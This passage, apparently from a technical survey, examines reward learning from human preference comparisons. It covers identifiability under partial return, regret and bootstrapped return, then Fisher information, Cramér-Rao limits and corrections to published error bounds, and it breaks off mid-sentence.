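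Shaping changes the return of an endless trajectory by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. It changes the return of an n-step segment by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), which also depends on the last state. For example, shaping adds 9 to the return of a one-step segment from the hall to the kitchen and nothing to the return of one that stays in the hall. Comparing these segments by partial return would reveal the shaping.

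### A reward at step one or step two

A two-step task without discounting shows how this affects comparisons. A robot can either collect a parcel and then deliver it, or sweep the floor and then rest. Sweeping gives a reward of 0.6 and resting gives 0. One possible reward function gives 1 for collecting the parcel and 0 for delivering it, while another gives 0 for collecting and 1 for delivering. Both give the parcel job a total of 1. They differ by potential shaping, with a potential of −1 for holding the parcel and 0 elsewhere.

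The table gives the chance, under the softmax model, that a person picks the parcel job over the sweeping job. The number before the slash is for a person who values collecting, and the number after it is for one who values delivering. Both understand the task and expect the robot to finish it.

| Clips compared | Partial return | Bootstrapped return | Cumulative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete task | 60% / 60% | 60% / 60% | 60% / 60% |
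| First step only | 60% / 35% | 60% / 60% | 60% / 60% |
| Second step only | 50% / 73% | 50% / 73% | 50% / 50% |

Complete trajectories cannot distinguish the two rewards, but a prefix of length one can, though only if people judge by partial return, which counts only what has happened so far. A person who values delivery and looks ahead also scores the prefix 1, because they count the delivery to come. Clips that begin at the second step distinguish the rewards for this person, because the score no longer includes the value of already having the parcel. If people judge by cumulative advantage, no clip distinguishes the rewards, because each action is equally good or bad under both.

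### Segments and complete trajectories

Skalse and colleagues work out how much ambiguity about the reward remains after unlimited comparisons based on discounted partial return. Their complete trajectories are infinite and begin in one of the task's starting states, while their segments may begin anywhere.

| Data | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Softmax choices between segments | Rewards of impossible transitions |
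| Softmax choices between complete trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potential in all starting states; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Error-free choices between segments | At least the scale of the reward; at most any distortion that preserves the order of rewards and keeps zero at zero; rewards of impossible transitions |
| Error-free choices between complete trajectories | At least the scale, the same kind of shaping and rewards of unreachable transitions |
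| Error-free choices between lotteries over complete trajectories | Exactly the scale, the same kind of shaping and rewards of unreachable transitions |

The result for softmax choices between segments is remarkably strong, since it recovers every reward that the robot could ever receive, including the constant. The proof compares a single step with an empty segment, one that contains a state but no action and so has a score of zero. If P is the probability that the person prefers the step, its reward is

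R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) log(P/(1 − P)).

It is hard to see how anyone would ask a person to choose between a clip of something happening and a clip of no duration. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on very flexible comparisons, and leave open what happens when segments have a minimum or maximum length.

If the compared prefixes have equal length, subtracting neighbouring scores gives the difference between any two rewards available at the same step. But adding 5 to every reward at step one, for example, wouldn't change the result of any comparison, so each step has one unknown constant. These constants must be equal if the reward doesn't depend on the step number and the same transitions can occur at different steps.

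### What mistakes reveal

The table shows, perhaps surprisingly, that a person who makes mistakes provides more information about the reward than one who never does. Suppose one option's reward is higher than the other's by 0.1 in one question and by 3 in another. A perfect judge picks the better option every time in both, so their answers show only which option is better. A person who follows the softmax model picks it 52% of the time in the first and 95% in the second, so their error rate also shows the size of the gap.

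Knowing only which of two trajectories is better can leave much about the reward unknown. Suppose two starting states each lead directly to a terminal state, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 5. A perfect judge would give the same answers if the 5 were 100. In other tasks, exact ties reveal more. Skalse and colleagues describe a task with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the lower-reward action twice is worth exactly as much as taking the other once, so the tie fixes the ratio between the two rewards. Choices between lotteries also reveal relative sizes, even if the judge makes no mistakes, because they show what odds of a good outcome a person would accept.

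The errors help only if the researcher knows how they depend on the gap between the options. If someone picks the worse option 27% of the time, whatever the options, their choices reveal only which option is better. *Time Will Tell* (2018), an economics paper, points out that noisy choices generally do not reveal preferences without assumptions about the noise, and shows that response times can replace some of those assumptions.

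The scale of the noise may be unknown even when its form is known. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model in which each chatbot answer has an average reward and a standard deviation. Multiplying all the averages and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged. The softmax model has the same problem when the rationality coefficient β is unknown. Not knowing the scale matters less than losing the ratios between rewards, because rescaling the whole reward doesn't change which policy is best.

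### Three ways partial return can fail

Knox and colleagues set a more practical standard, calling a preference model identifiable if unlimited answers to every pair of segments of some fixed length always lead to a reward with the same optimal policies as the true reward. The learned reward values may differ from the true ones, but the learner must also find the discount factor, which Skalse and colleagues take as given. Knox and colleagues prove that partial return can fail to be identifiable in three situations.

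Without noise in the answers, even unlimited comparisons can fail to reveal which action is better. In one example, a safe action has a reward of 0, while a risky action wins or loses with equal probability. Losing costs 10. If winning pays 11, the risky action is worth 0.5 on average and is the better choice, but if winning pays 9, it is worth −0.5 and the safe action is better. A person who judges partial return perfectly ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases. With softmax noise and β = 1, the person would wrongly prefer the safe clip to the winning clip about once in 60,000 answers if winning pays 11 and once in 8,100 if it pays 9. That difference is detectable with unlimited data, but not in any realistic study.

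This failure can also occur without randomness. Suppose a robot can quit for a reward of −3 or finish in two steps with a reward of −1 each. Finishing is better, but quitting would be better if each step had a reward of −2. A perfect judge who compares single steps prefers an ordinary step to quitting in both cases.

Partial return can also fail when trajectories have different lengths, even if the answers are noisy. Comparisons of equally long segments can't reveal a constant c added to every step. But if two ways of completing the task have lengths L₁ and L₂, the constant changes the gap between their returns by c(L₁ − L₂). Suppose a route of 4 steps has a return of 6 and a route of 10 steps has a return of 3. Adding 1 to every step makes the returns 10 and 13, so the robot now takes the long route.

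This is consistent with the result of Skalse and colleagues, which allows segments of different lengths. Comparing one step with two steps reveals the constant, as long as the person adds up rewards and treats the missing step as worth zero. If every trajectory has the same length, the constant is harmless. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers often force tasks to have a fixed length.

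The remaining failure occurs when segments contain only one transition, because discounting then does not affect the score. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and another gives nothing now but 1.5 at the next step. The delayed reward is worth 1.35 with γ = 0.9 and 0.75 with γ = 0.5, so the best action depends on γ. Comparisons of single transitions are the same for both values of γ. Knox and colleagues point out that prominent work on fine-tuning language models uses segments of this length.

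### Why segment regret passes the test

Segment regret passes under weak conditions on the choice probabilities. The person must choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time, and choose evenly when the regrets are equal. The answers can therefore follow the softmax model or contain no errors. As in the test for partial return, the data must cover every pair of segments of the chosen length, and the learner must be able to consider every reward function and discount factor.

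The proof relies on regret never being negative. The segments that no other segment ranks above are exactly those with zero regret, and they contain only optimal actions. Since the data include every segment, these segments include all the optimal actions in every state, which is enough to determine the optimal policies.

In the risky example, a person who judges by regret is indifferent between the winning and losing clips, because both show the same decision. If the reward for winning is 11, they prefer either clip to the safe one, and if it is 9, they prefer the safe one to both. They can answer this way only if, as the theorem assumes, they know the odds and can recognise a good decision after a bad outcome.

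Comparisons based on regret identify the best policy but reveal less about the reward. Skalse and colleagues show that the advantage function determines the reward only up to potential shaping and what they call S′-redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible next states without changing the average. Because regret-based comparisons depend on the reward only through the advantage, even unlimited comparisons leave at least this much ambiguity.

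### When the ambiguity matters

Potential shaping is harmless as long as the task stays the same. It subtracts the average potential of the starting states from every policy's expected return, so the ranking of policies does not change. Skalse and colleagues conclude that in a fixed environment, softmax choices between segments, or between complete trajectories, provide enough information to find an optimal policy. Error-free choices between segments do not always provide enough.

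The ambiguity can matter when the task changes. Suppose the parcel robot gets a battery that lasts only one step. If the person values collecting, the robot should collect the parcel for a reward of 1, but if they value delivering, it should sweep for 0.6. We can't tell which is right from answers about the complete two-step task. Shaping usually leaves the best behavior unchanged even when the environment changes, but it doesn't here because the task ends with the robot holding the parcel, a state whose potential isn't zero.

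Shaping also depends on the environment when the reward cannot depend on the next state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps, in which each step has its own potential and the change to the reward involves the average potential of the next state. That average depends on the transition probabilities, so a change that preserves the best policy under one set of probabilities may alter it under another.

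S′-redistribution causes worse problems. Suppose an action leads to a clean room or a dirty room with equal probability. Rewards of 2 for the clean room and 0 for the dirty room average 1, as do rewards of −8 and 10. If a new robot reaches the clean room 90% of the time, the averages become 1.8 and −6.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward learned up to S′-redistribution can imply any average. This ambiguity affects learning from regret, but comparisons by partial return avoid it because the person sees which room the robot reached and judges that outcome.

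Some environments lack the variation a learner needs. If every prompt had the same amount of clutter, unlimited answers from the user with weights (2, −1) would reveal the 2 for warmth but nothing about the −1 for clutter. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove a general version for linear rewards. If a second environment allows feature differences that the first cannot produce, some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from the first but conflicts with feedback from the second.

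### Small and unlimited amounts of feedback

Other kinds of feedback can also provide information about the reward. Larian and colleagues study *machine teaching*, in which a teacher who already knows the reward chooses examples for a learner. Their teacher can demonstrate good behaviour, compare two trajectories, correct a trajectory or press an emergency stop, which signals that freezing at that point was better than carrying on. They assume the teacher makes no errors, so every piece of feedback rules out some reward weights, and they measure the volume of the weights that remain.

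With five pieces of feedback in a small grid with two features, demonstrations left the smallest volume of possible reward weights. A demonstration shows that the chosen action was at least as good as every alternative in each state visited, whereas a comparison provides a single inequality. One demonstration left only a narrow range of weights, and further demonstrations changed it little. It took 15 to 20 comparisons to reach a similar range. The range was still wide after 20 corrections or 20 emergency stops.

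With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest volume of candidate rewards, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. Comparisons can rank any pair of trajectories, including two poor ones that a demonstration would leave unranked. Larian and colleagues prove that comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity than each of the other types, but the strictness depends on assuming that at least one comparison adds something the other feedback doesn't already imply. The proof therefore mostly establishes that comparisons are never worse.

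*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that unlimited demonstrations by an expert whose errors follow a softmax rule identify a state-action reward only up to potential shaping. Softmax choices between segments can also remove the ambiguity due to shaping.

Larian and colleagues also tested their teaching method on 50 random grids that shared one reward, keeping ten for testing. The method first picked grids that could rule out different weights, then feedback within them. The learned rewards led to optimal behaviour on all ten test grids with every type of feedback, while the same amount of feedback spread at random did not. In a second set of grids, which contained lava, random comparisons did worse than random emergency stops. Two random trajectories rarely differed in whether the robot touched lava, but the stops tended to come just before it did.

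## Fisher information and error bounds for comparisons

A few hundred answers leave two kinds of uncertainty about the reward. One is ambiguity built into the questions, which would remain even with unlimited answers. The other is random error, which can be small for one part of the reward and large for another. The Fisher information matrix describes how much the answers reveal about the reward weights θ in each direction. Information is high in a direction if a small change in θ that way would make a person's typical answers noticeably less probable.

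### The information in one choice

Suppose a person picks one of K options according to the softmax model. Write φᵢ for the features of option i, pᵢ for its probability and φ̄ = Σⱼ pⱼφⱼ for the average features, weighted by those probabilities. The logarithm of pᵢ is

θ·φᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(θ·φⱼ),

and its gradient with respect to θ is φᵢ − φ̄. This gradient averages zero over the possible choices. The Fisher information is its covariance:

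I(θ) = Σᵢ pᵢ (φᵢ − φ̄)(φᵢ − φ̄)ᵀ.

The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so each product is a square matrix with one row and one column per feature. Schacht and colleagues derive the same matrix from the second derivatives of the log-likelihood, which don't depend on the person's choice.

With two options, let z = φ_A − φ_B be the feature difference and p the probability of choosing A. Then φ_A − φ̄ = (1 − p)z and φ_B − φ̄ = −pz, so

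I(θ) = [p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²] zzᵀ = p(1 − p) zzᵀ.

Take the user with weights (2, −1) for warmth and clutter, and let golden haze have features (0.9, 0.1) and grey drizzle (0.3, 0.5). The difference is z = (0.6, −0.4), the gap between the scores is 1.6, and p(1 − p) = 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.14. With a semicolon between rows, the information is

0.14 × [0.36, −0.24; −0.24, 0.16] = [0.050, −0.034; −0.034, 0.022].

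This matrix has no information in the direction (2, 3), which is perpendicular to z. A user with weights (4, 2) likes clutter, yet has the same gap of 1.6 and gives each answer with the same probability, so repeating the question would never distinguish the two users.

A choice among more options can cover more directions. Adding two ambience phrases with features (0.5, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.1) gives the four prompts with scores 2.1, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.5 from the earlier example. One choice among them has information [0.070, −0.018; −0.018, 0.015], which is positive in every direction. In general, a choice among K options covers at most K − 1 directions. Schacht and colleagues fitted 768 weights to between 60 and 300 four-way answers from GPT-4.1-mini. Sixty answers cover at most 180 directions, so in at least 588 others only the penalty on large weights determined the estimate.

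### Saturation

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when both options are equally likely and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes certain. The table shows how many answers a learner needs at each gap to get as much information as one answer gives at gap zero, if the feature difference stays the same.

| Gap between scores | Chance of the better option | p(1 − p) | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
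| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 1.3 |
| 1.6 | 83% | 0.14 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 38 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 5,500 |

For large gaps, p(1 − p) is close to exp(−gap), so each extra unit of gap nearly triples the number of answers needed. The last row isn't far-fetched, since *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) gives the same probability, 0.99995, as the extreme case when every score lies between −5 and 5. The paper's proofs require bounded scores partly because p(1 − p) would otherwise have no lower limit above zero.

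A question with 50/50 odds is not always the most informative, because information also depends on how much the options' features differ. Doubling the length of the feature difference z quadruples zzᵀ, but it also doubles the gap, which makes the answer more predictable. Along a fixed direction with a nonzero gap, the information peaks when the gap is about 2.4 and the person picks the better option 92% of the time.

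Careless answers make saturation worse. Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random. This reduces the information from 0.14 zzᵀ to 0.10 zzᵀ at a gap of 1.6, and from 0.0066 zzᵀ to 0.0007 zzᵀ at a gap of 5. The size of a large gap can be estimated only from how rarely the person picks the worse option, and a careless answer looks the same as a rare genuine mistake.

### Adding answers and the Cramér-Rao bound

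The log-likelihood of independent answers is a sum, so their information matrices add up. Suppose the user also compares two lighting phrases on their own: low sun, with features (0.9, 0.2), and moonlight, with (0.1, 0.2). The feature difference is (0.8, 0) and the gap is again 1.6. This question gives information about warmth and none about clutter. A hundred answers to each question give

14 × [1.00, −0.24; −0.24, 0.16],

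which has an inverse because the two questions together cover both directions. Independence is an assumption about people. If a user who liked an early image keeps picking its later versions out of habit, the sum overstates the information.

The Cramér-Rao bound limits the accuracy of unbiased estimators, those whose average over repeated data sets equals the true θ. The covariance matrix of such an estimator is at least I(θ)⁻¹ in the Loewner order, so the variance of its estimate of v·θ is at least vᵀI(θ)⁻¹v for any direction v. In the example, the standard errors can't be below 0.33 for warmth and 0.84 for clutter. The standard error of the estimated gap between haze and drizzle has a lower limit of only 0.27, because the errors in the two weights partly cancel. A learner can therefore predict a user's answers well while estimating one of the weights poorly.

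With large samples, the maximum likelihood estimate comes close to this limit. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that its error when fitted to n complete rankings of K options is approximately normal with covariance I(θ)⁻¹/n, where I(θ) is the information in one ranking. They also show that splitting each ranking into pairs, as was done for the language model InstructGPT, gives an estimate that still approaches the true weights but has a larger variance.

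The bound applies only to unbiased estimators, and this restriction matters when there are few answers. An estimator that always returns zero is biased and has zero variance. For a more sensible example, suppose a user with a single true weight, θ = 1, makes ten comparisons between an option with feature 1 and an option with feature 0. The information is 10 × 0.197 = 1.97, so an unbiased estimate would have a variance of at least 0.51. The regularised estimate with λ = 1 has a mean squared error of 0.29, because the penalty pulls it towards zero and prevents extreme values. The unpenalised estimate is infinite whenever the user picks the same option all ten times, which happens in more than 4% of data sets, so it has no finite variance.

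Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, address both problems for a fixed list of paired questions. BTL (Bradley-Terry-Luce) is another name for the two-option softmax model. They prove lower bounds on the worst-case error that depend on the same Fisher information but don't require an unbiased estimator. They also derive how many answers are enough for a finite, unique, unpenalised estimate to exist with high probability. An invertible information matrix alone does not ensure this. If the recorded answers all point the same way along some direction, the size of the estimate in that direction depends mostly on the strength of the penalty.

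### An upper bound from the same matrix

A lower limit on the error can't guarantee that an estimate is good. Schacht and colleagues give an upper limit for the regularised estimate θ̂. Let θ\* be the true weights and let I_λ = I(θ\*) + λ·Id, where Id is the identity matrix and I(θ\*) is the total information from all answers. Their theorem is

E[(θ̂ − θ\*)(θ̂ − θ\*)ᵀ] ≤ (1 − r)⁻⁴ I_λ⁻¹

in the Loewner order. It has two assumptions. One is that there is a number r below 1 such that, for every possible set of answers,

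√((θ̂ − θ\*)ᵀ I(θ\*) (θ̂ − θ\*)) ≤ r.

The other is that ‖θ\*‖² ≤ 1/λ, so the penalty is not too strong for the size of the true weights.

The proof starts from the fact that the gradient of the regularised log-likelihood is zero at θ̂. If g is the gradient at θ\*, then θ̂ − θ\* = H⁻¹g, where H describes the curvature between the two points. Schacht and colleagues argue that H ≥ (1 − r)² I_λ and put this into the error matrix E[H⁻¹ggᵀH⁻¹]. They finish with

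E[ggᵀ] = I(θ\*) + λ²θ\*θ\*ᵀ ≤ I_λ,

where the inequality uses the assumption about ‖θ\*‖.

They take H to be the curvature at a single point between θ\* and θ̂. With several features, such a point need not exist, but the average curvature along the line between them always works:

H = ∫₀¹ I_λ(θ\* + t(θ̂ − θ\*)) dt, where I_λ(θ) = I(θ) + λ·Id.

This is easy to correct. Three other problems are more serious, and Schacht and colleagues kept all of them in the revised version of 16 February 2026.

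### Estimates far from the truth

The assumption about r has to hold for every data set the user could produce, however unlikely. In the example with ten comparisons, the user picks the option with feature 1 at most five times in about 10% of data sets. Five picks give an estimate of 0, and the distance from the truth is then 1 × √1.97 = 1.4, which is above the limit. If the user never picks that option, the distance is 3.7.

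Collecting more answers does not make the condition more likely to hold, although Schacht and colleagues expect it to hold with high probability once there is enough data. I(θ\*) in their distance grows with the number of answers about as fast as the squared error shrinks. In large samples, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution whose mean is d, the number of features. The chance that it is below 1 is 68% for one feature, 39% for two and 0.02% for ten. With 768 features, the typical distance would be about 28. A strong penalty can reduce the distance, but its effect fades as data accumulate.

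A better condition limits the error in the gaps that people judged. Let ρ be a number such that |z·(θ̂ − θ\*)| ≤ ρ for the feature difference z of every question. This error shrinks as answers accumulate. Li and Xu prove, rather than assume, that with enough answers it is small for all questions at once with high probability. A bound on the average error over all data sets still needs a ρ that holds for every data set, because rare bad estimates count towards the average.

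### The curvature of the logistic loss

To compare H with I_λ, Schacht and colleagues use self-concordance, a condition on how fast the curvature of a function can change. The standard form requires the third derivative to be at most twice the 3/2 power of the second derivative. They describe the negative log-likelihood of softmax choices as a standard example, but with two options this function is the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−u)), which is not self-concordant in this sense. Here u is the gap in favour of the chosen option.

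The second derivative of the logistic loss is p(1 − p), and the size of its third derivative is p(1 − p)|1 − 2p|. For a large gap u, both are close to exp(−u), while the second derivative to the power 3/2 is close to exp(−1.5u). The ratio of the third derivative's size to this power therefore grows without limit as u increases. At a gap of 10, it is about 148, which exceeds the bound of 2.

The inequality in the proof fails as a result. For one comparison with a true gap of 5 and an estimated gap of 7, the distance used in the theorem is 2 × √0.0066 = 0.16. The curvature at the estimate should therefore be at least (1 − 0.16)², or 70%, of the curvature at the truth, but it is 14%.

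In *Self-concordant analysis for logistic regression* (2009), Bach replaces the standard condition with one that the logistic loss satisfies: the third derivative is at most a constant times the second. Here the constant is 1, so the logarithm of the curvature changes by at most 1 for each unit change in the gap. *Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression* (2018) proves a version of this condition for any norm. If no gap is wrong by more than ρ, the curvature at a fraction t of the way from θ\* to θ̂ is at least exp(−tρ) times the curvature at θ\*. Averaging over t gives

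H ≥ I_λ/c, where c = ρ/(1 − exp(−ρ)) ≤ exp(ρ).

The simpler value exp(ρ) leads to a factor of exp(2ρ) in the error bound, because H⁻¹ appears twice in the error matrix. The averaged value c leads to a factor of c², which is far smaller when ρ is large. At ρ = 3, c² is about 10 and exp(2ρ) is about 403. *Adaptivity of averaged stochastic gradient descent to local strong convexity* (2013) uses the same averaging to avoid an exponential factor. The argument also works for K options if ρ bounds the error in the gap between any two options in the same question.

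The penalty offers another possible solution. *Communication-Efficient Distributed Optimization of Self-Concordant Empirical Loss* (2015) shows that several loss functions become self-concordant once they include a penalty on squared weights. The features in the prompt system have length 1, so their differences have length at most 2, and λ ≥ 1 is enough for the standard condition. The experiments used λ = 100, but the theorem's other assumption then requires ‖θ\*‖ ≤ 0.1, and the simulated users had weights of length 1. Every estimate would also still have to be within a distance of 1, now measured with I_λ.

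### From curvature to a bound on the error

The last problem concerns matrices. From H⁻¹ ≤ cI_λ⁻¹, Schacht and colleagues conclude that H⁻¹ggᵀH⁻¹ is at most c²I_λ⁻¹ggᵀI_λ⁻¹ on average. For ordinary positive numbers this would be correct, but A ≤ B does not imply AXA ≤ BXB for matrices, even when X is the identity. Take

A = [2, 1; 1, 1] and B = [3, 1; 1, 1].

B − A = [1, 0; 0, 0] has no negative eigenvalue, so A ≤ B. Their squares are A² = [5, 3; 3, 2] and B² = [10, 4; 4, 2]. For v = (1, −3), vᵀA²v = 5 and vᵀB²v = 4, so A² ≤ B² does not hold.

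The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality provides a valid replacement. For any direction v,

(v·(θ̂ − θ\*))² = (vᵀH⁻¹g)² ≤ (vᵀH⁻¹v)(gᵀH⁻¹g) ≤ c² (vᵀI_λ⁻¹v)(gᵀI_λ⁻¹g).

Only the last factor still depends on the answers. Its average is the trace of I_λ⁻¹E[ggᵀ], the sum of that matrix's diagonal entries. Since E[ggᵀ] ≤ I_λ, the trace is at most d. The inequality holds for every v, so

E[(θ̂ − θ\*)(θ̂ − θ\*)ᵀ] ≤ d c² I_λ⁻¹ ≤ d exp(2ρ) I_λ⁻¹.

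The factor d comes from requiring a guarantee for each direction separately. For the total error weighted by I_λ, the same steps give d c², which is what the theorem would imply with c² in place of (1 − r)⁻⁴. The assumption ‖θ\*‖² ≤ 1/λ can also be dropped. If the true weights are larger, the bound grows by a factor of λ‖θ\*‖².

To obtain a ρ that holds for every data set, the learner can restrict θ̂ to weights of length at most B, provided θ\* also satisfies this limit. If no feature vector is longer than L, every gap lies between −2LB and 2LB, so ρ = 4LB. The gradient need not be zero when θ̂ is on the edge of the allowed region. However, moving from θ̂ towards θ\* can't increase the objective, which gives

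(θ̂ − θ\*)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ\*) ≤ g·(θ̂ − θ\*).

By Cauchy-Schwarz, the left side is then at most gᵀH⁻¹g, and another use of the inequality gives the same bound as before.

The table applies these results to the ten comparisons with θ = 1 and λ = 1. The estimate is wrong by at most 2.63 in all eleven possible data sets, so ρ = 2.63 without any restriction.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Actual mean squared error of the regularised estimate | 0.29 |
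| Cramér-Rao limit for an unbiased estimate | 0.51 |
| Upper bound of Schacht and colleagues | not available, since r = 3.7 |
| Repaired bound with c² | 2.7 |
| Repaired bound with exp(2ρ) | 65 |

The repaired bound is correct but loose, and it becomes much looser with more features. When features and weights have length 1, as in the prompt system's simulated users, ρ = 4 and c² = 17. With 768 features and λ = 1, the bound is then about 13,000 times the inverse information, which is too loose to determine how many questions to ask. It does show that the guaranteed error shrinks in every direction when the information matrix grows and c stays fixed. The large-sample result of Zhu and colleagues is a better reason to seek informative questions, since it has no such constants.

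### High-probability bounds and the size of the reward

Many proofs about reward learning bound the error with high probability instead of on average. For n paired comparisons, Zhu and colleagues restrict the weights to length at most B and the features to length at most L. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate satisfies

‖θ̂ − θ\*‖²_(Σ + λ·Id) ≤ C² [(d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²],

where C is a constant, Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the questions, and ‖v‖²_M means vᵀMv. With λ = 0, which they allow when the questions cover every direction, the left side is the average squared error in the gaps that the person judged.

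The number γ is p(1 − p) at the largest possible gap. The lemma gives it as 1/(2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB)), but two scores between −LB and LB can differ by 2LB, and the proof correctly uses 2LB. If LB = 1, γ is 0.105 instead of the 0.197 from the lemma's formula. If LB = 5, γ is 0.000045.

The error bound depends exponentially on the size of the reward because the proof divides the random error in the gradient by a lower bound on the curvature of the loss, γΣ. The guaranteed squared error therefore scales as 1/γ², and since γ is roughly exp(−2LB), it grows like exp(4LB). Fisher information suggests that the average squared error would be only about d/(γn), even if every question had the largest gap. The bound has an extra factor of 1/γ because the proof uses only the fact that the noise in each answer is at most 1, and not that its variance is p(1 − p).

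For trajectories, Zhu and colleagues replace z with the difference between the two trajectories' features, each summed over all steps. The largest possible gap then grows with the number of steps, and so does the exponent.

A small average error over the questions also doesn't guarantee a good decision. Zhu and colleagues describe four options with rewards −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. All but one of the questions compare the two worst options. The remaining question compares the options worth −1 and 0, and the person has a 27% chance of getting it wrong. After that mistake, the learner overrates a feature that only the two worst options have, so it may choose one of them and lose at least 1. The expected loss stays above 0.1 however many times the person compares the two worst options. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by scoring options pessimistically, subtracting more from an option's estimated reward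 when the data contain little information about it.

Bounds with no visible exponential factor usually assume small rewards. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and bounds the sum of squared gap errors by 2e·log(N/δ), where N is the number of candidate reward functions. The factor 2e arises because p(1 − p) is at least 1/(2e) in that range. But the proof compares squared errors, so the factor should also be squared, which raises it from 5.4 to about 30. If rewards could range from 0 to 5, the same argument would give a factor of about 23,000.

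Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, ask whether a learner that chooses its own comparisons can avoid needing exponentially more of them as the range of rewards grows. They point out that an error in the reward is roughly the error in the choice probability p divided by p(1 − p). If a language model's answers are always compared with those of a weak model, they nearly always win, and the comparisons reveal little about how to improve. Their method periodically replaces the competitor with the policy it has learned so far. With this method, the number of comparisons needed to find a good policy grows polynomially with the range of rewards. Questions with large reward gaps still saturate, but the method finds good behaviour without needing to measure those gaps accurately.

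Li and Xu refine the analysis for a fixed list of questions. They split the error of the unpenalised estimate into a random part that is linear in the noise, a bias, and a smaller remainder. With enough answers, its worst-case error is within constant and logarithmic factors of the best possible. The number required depends on the effective rank of the inverse information matrix, which is roughly how many directions account for most of the uncertainty. Earlier results depended on the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix, so a single poorly covered direction could make them very pessimistic.

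*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that has to infer the true state from noisy observations. Its error bound has a sampling term, a term for errors in the inferred features, and a term for the penalty. More comparisons shrink only the sampling term, so the feature errors remain if the learner's model of the environment stays wrong.

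### The cost of an unknown value function

If people judge by bootstrapped return, the learner has to estimate their value function V along with the reward r. The information matrix then has a block I_rr for the reward parameters, a block I_VV for the values, and blocks I_rV and I_Vr that link them. If the learner knew V, it would have information I_rr about the reward.

When V is unknown, a change in the values can partly hide a change in the reward. Suppose the reward parameters move by a and the values by b. Near the truth, the expected log-likelihood falls by half of

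aᵀI_rr a + 2aᵀI_rV b + bᵀI_VV b.

The change in values that hides a best is b = −I_VV⁻¹I_Vr a. Substituting it leaves aᵀMa, where

M = I_rr − I_rV I_VV⁻¹ I_Vr.

M is the information left about the reward parameters when V is also unknown, and its inverse is the Cramér-Rao bound for those parameters. If the answers depend only on differences between state values, I_VV has no inverse until the learner fixes the value of one state, for example at zero.

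Suppose there is one reward weight and one value weight, and clip A always has one more unit of the reward feature than clip B. Their end states either match or differ by one unit of the value feature. Let the true reward weight be 0.96 and the true value weight be 0. The person then picks A with probability p = 0.72, so p(1 − p) = 0.20 for every question, but the learner doesn't know that the value weight is 0.

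| 100 comparisons | I_rr | I_rV | I_VV | Information left | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clips always end in the same state | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0.22 |
| 50 end in the same state; A has the higher feature value in 50 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.32 |
| A always has the higher feature value | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | no estimate |
| A has the higher feature value in 50; B has it in 50 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0.22 |

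If both clips always end in the same state, V cancels from every comparison, so there is no loss to subtract. In the mixed case, the 50 comparisons with different endings measure only the sum of the two weights, so they add no information about the reward. Balanced endings also avoid the loss in this small example, but they are harder to arrange when every state has its own unknown value.

Shared end states also reduce saturation. Large values often create large gaps between clips with different end states, which makes p(1 − p) small, but only the rewards affect the gap when the clips share an end state. This helps explain why matching the end states mattered most in Marklund and Van Roy's simulation when the values were large.

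The same formula applies when the unknown quantity is how closely a person pays attention. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the log-odds of an answer are βΔ, where Δ is the reward gap and β measures attention. For one question, the information matrix for Δ and β is p(1 − p) times [β², βΔ; βΔ, Δ²]. If the gap isn't zero, the information left about Δ is

p(1 − p)(β² − β²Δ²/Δ²) = 0,

so the answers determine only the product βΔ. Even when β is known, the information about Δ is proportional to β². A distracted person may therefore choose each option half the time, which makes p(1 − p) as large as possible, while their answers carry almost no information about the reward.

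## Additive features and the one-quarter bound

A user can give six answers about a pair of six-step trajectories either by comparing the two states at each step or by comparing the two prefixes up to each step. Schacht and colleagues choose their trajectories with a formula for state comparisons but show users prefixes, so they need to know how much information this change loses. They prove that, on the same trajectories, prefix comparisons carry at least one quarter of the information of state comparisons, however long the trajectories are.

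### The premises

The theorem assumes additive features. If φ(s_h) is the feature vector of the state at step h, the features of the prefix up to that step are

ψ_h = φ(s₁) + φ(s₂) + … + φ(s_h).

With a linear reward, additive features make the score of a prefix equal to its partial return. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a user who judges by bootstrapped return, unless both prefixes have equally good prospects. It also doesn't cover features that aren't sums, such as the CLIP embeddings of unfinished prompts.

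The other premise is the uniform-choice approximation. The information in an answer depends on the choice probabilities, and these depend on the weights θ, which nobody knows before the user has answered anything. Schacht and colleagues replace every probability with 1/K. The information in one choice among options with features x₁, …, x_K then becomes

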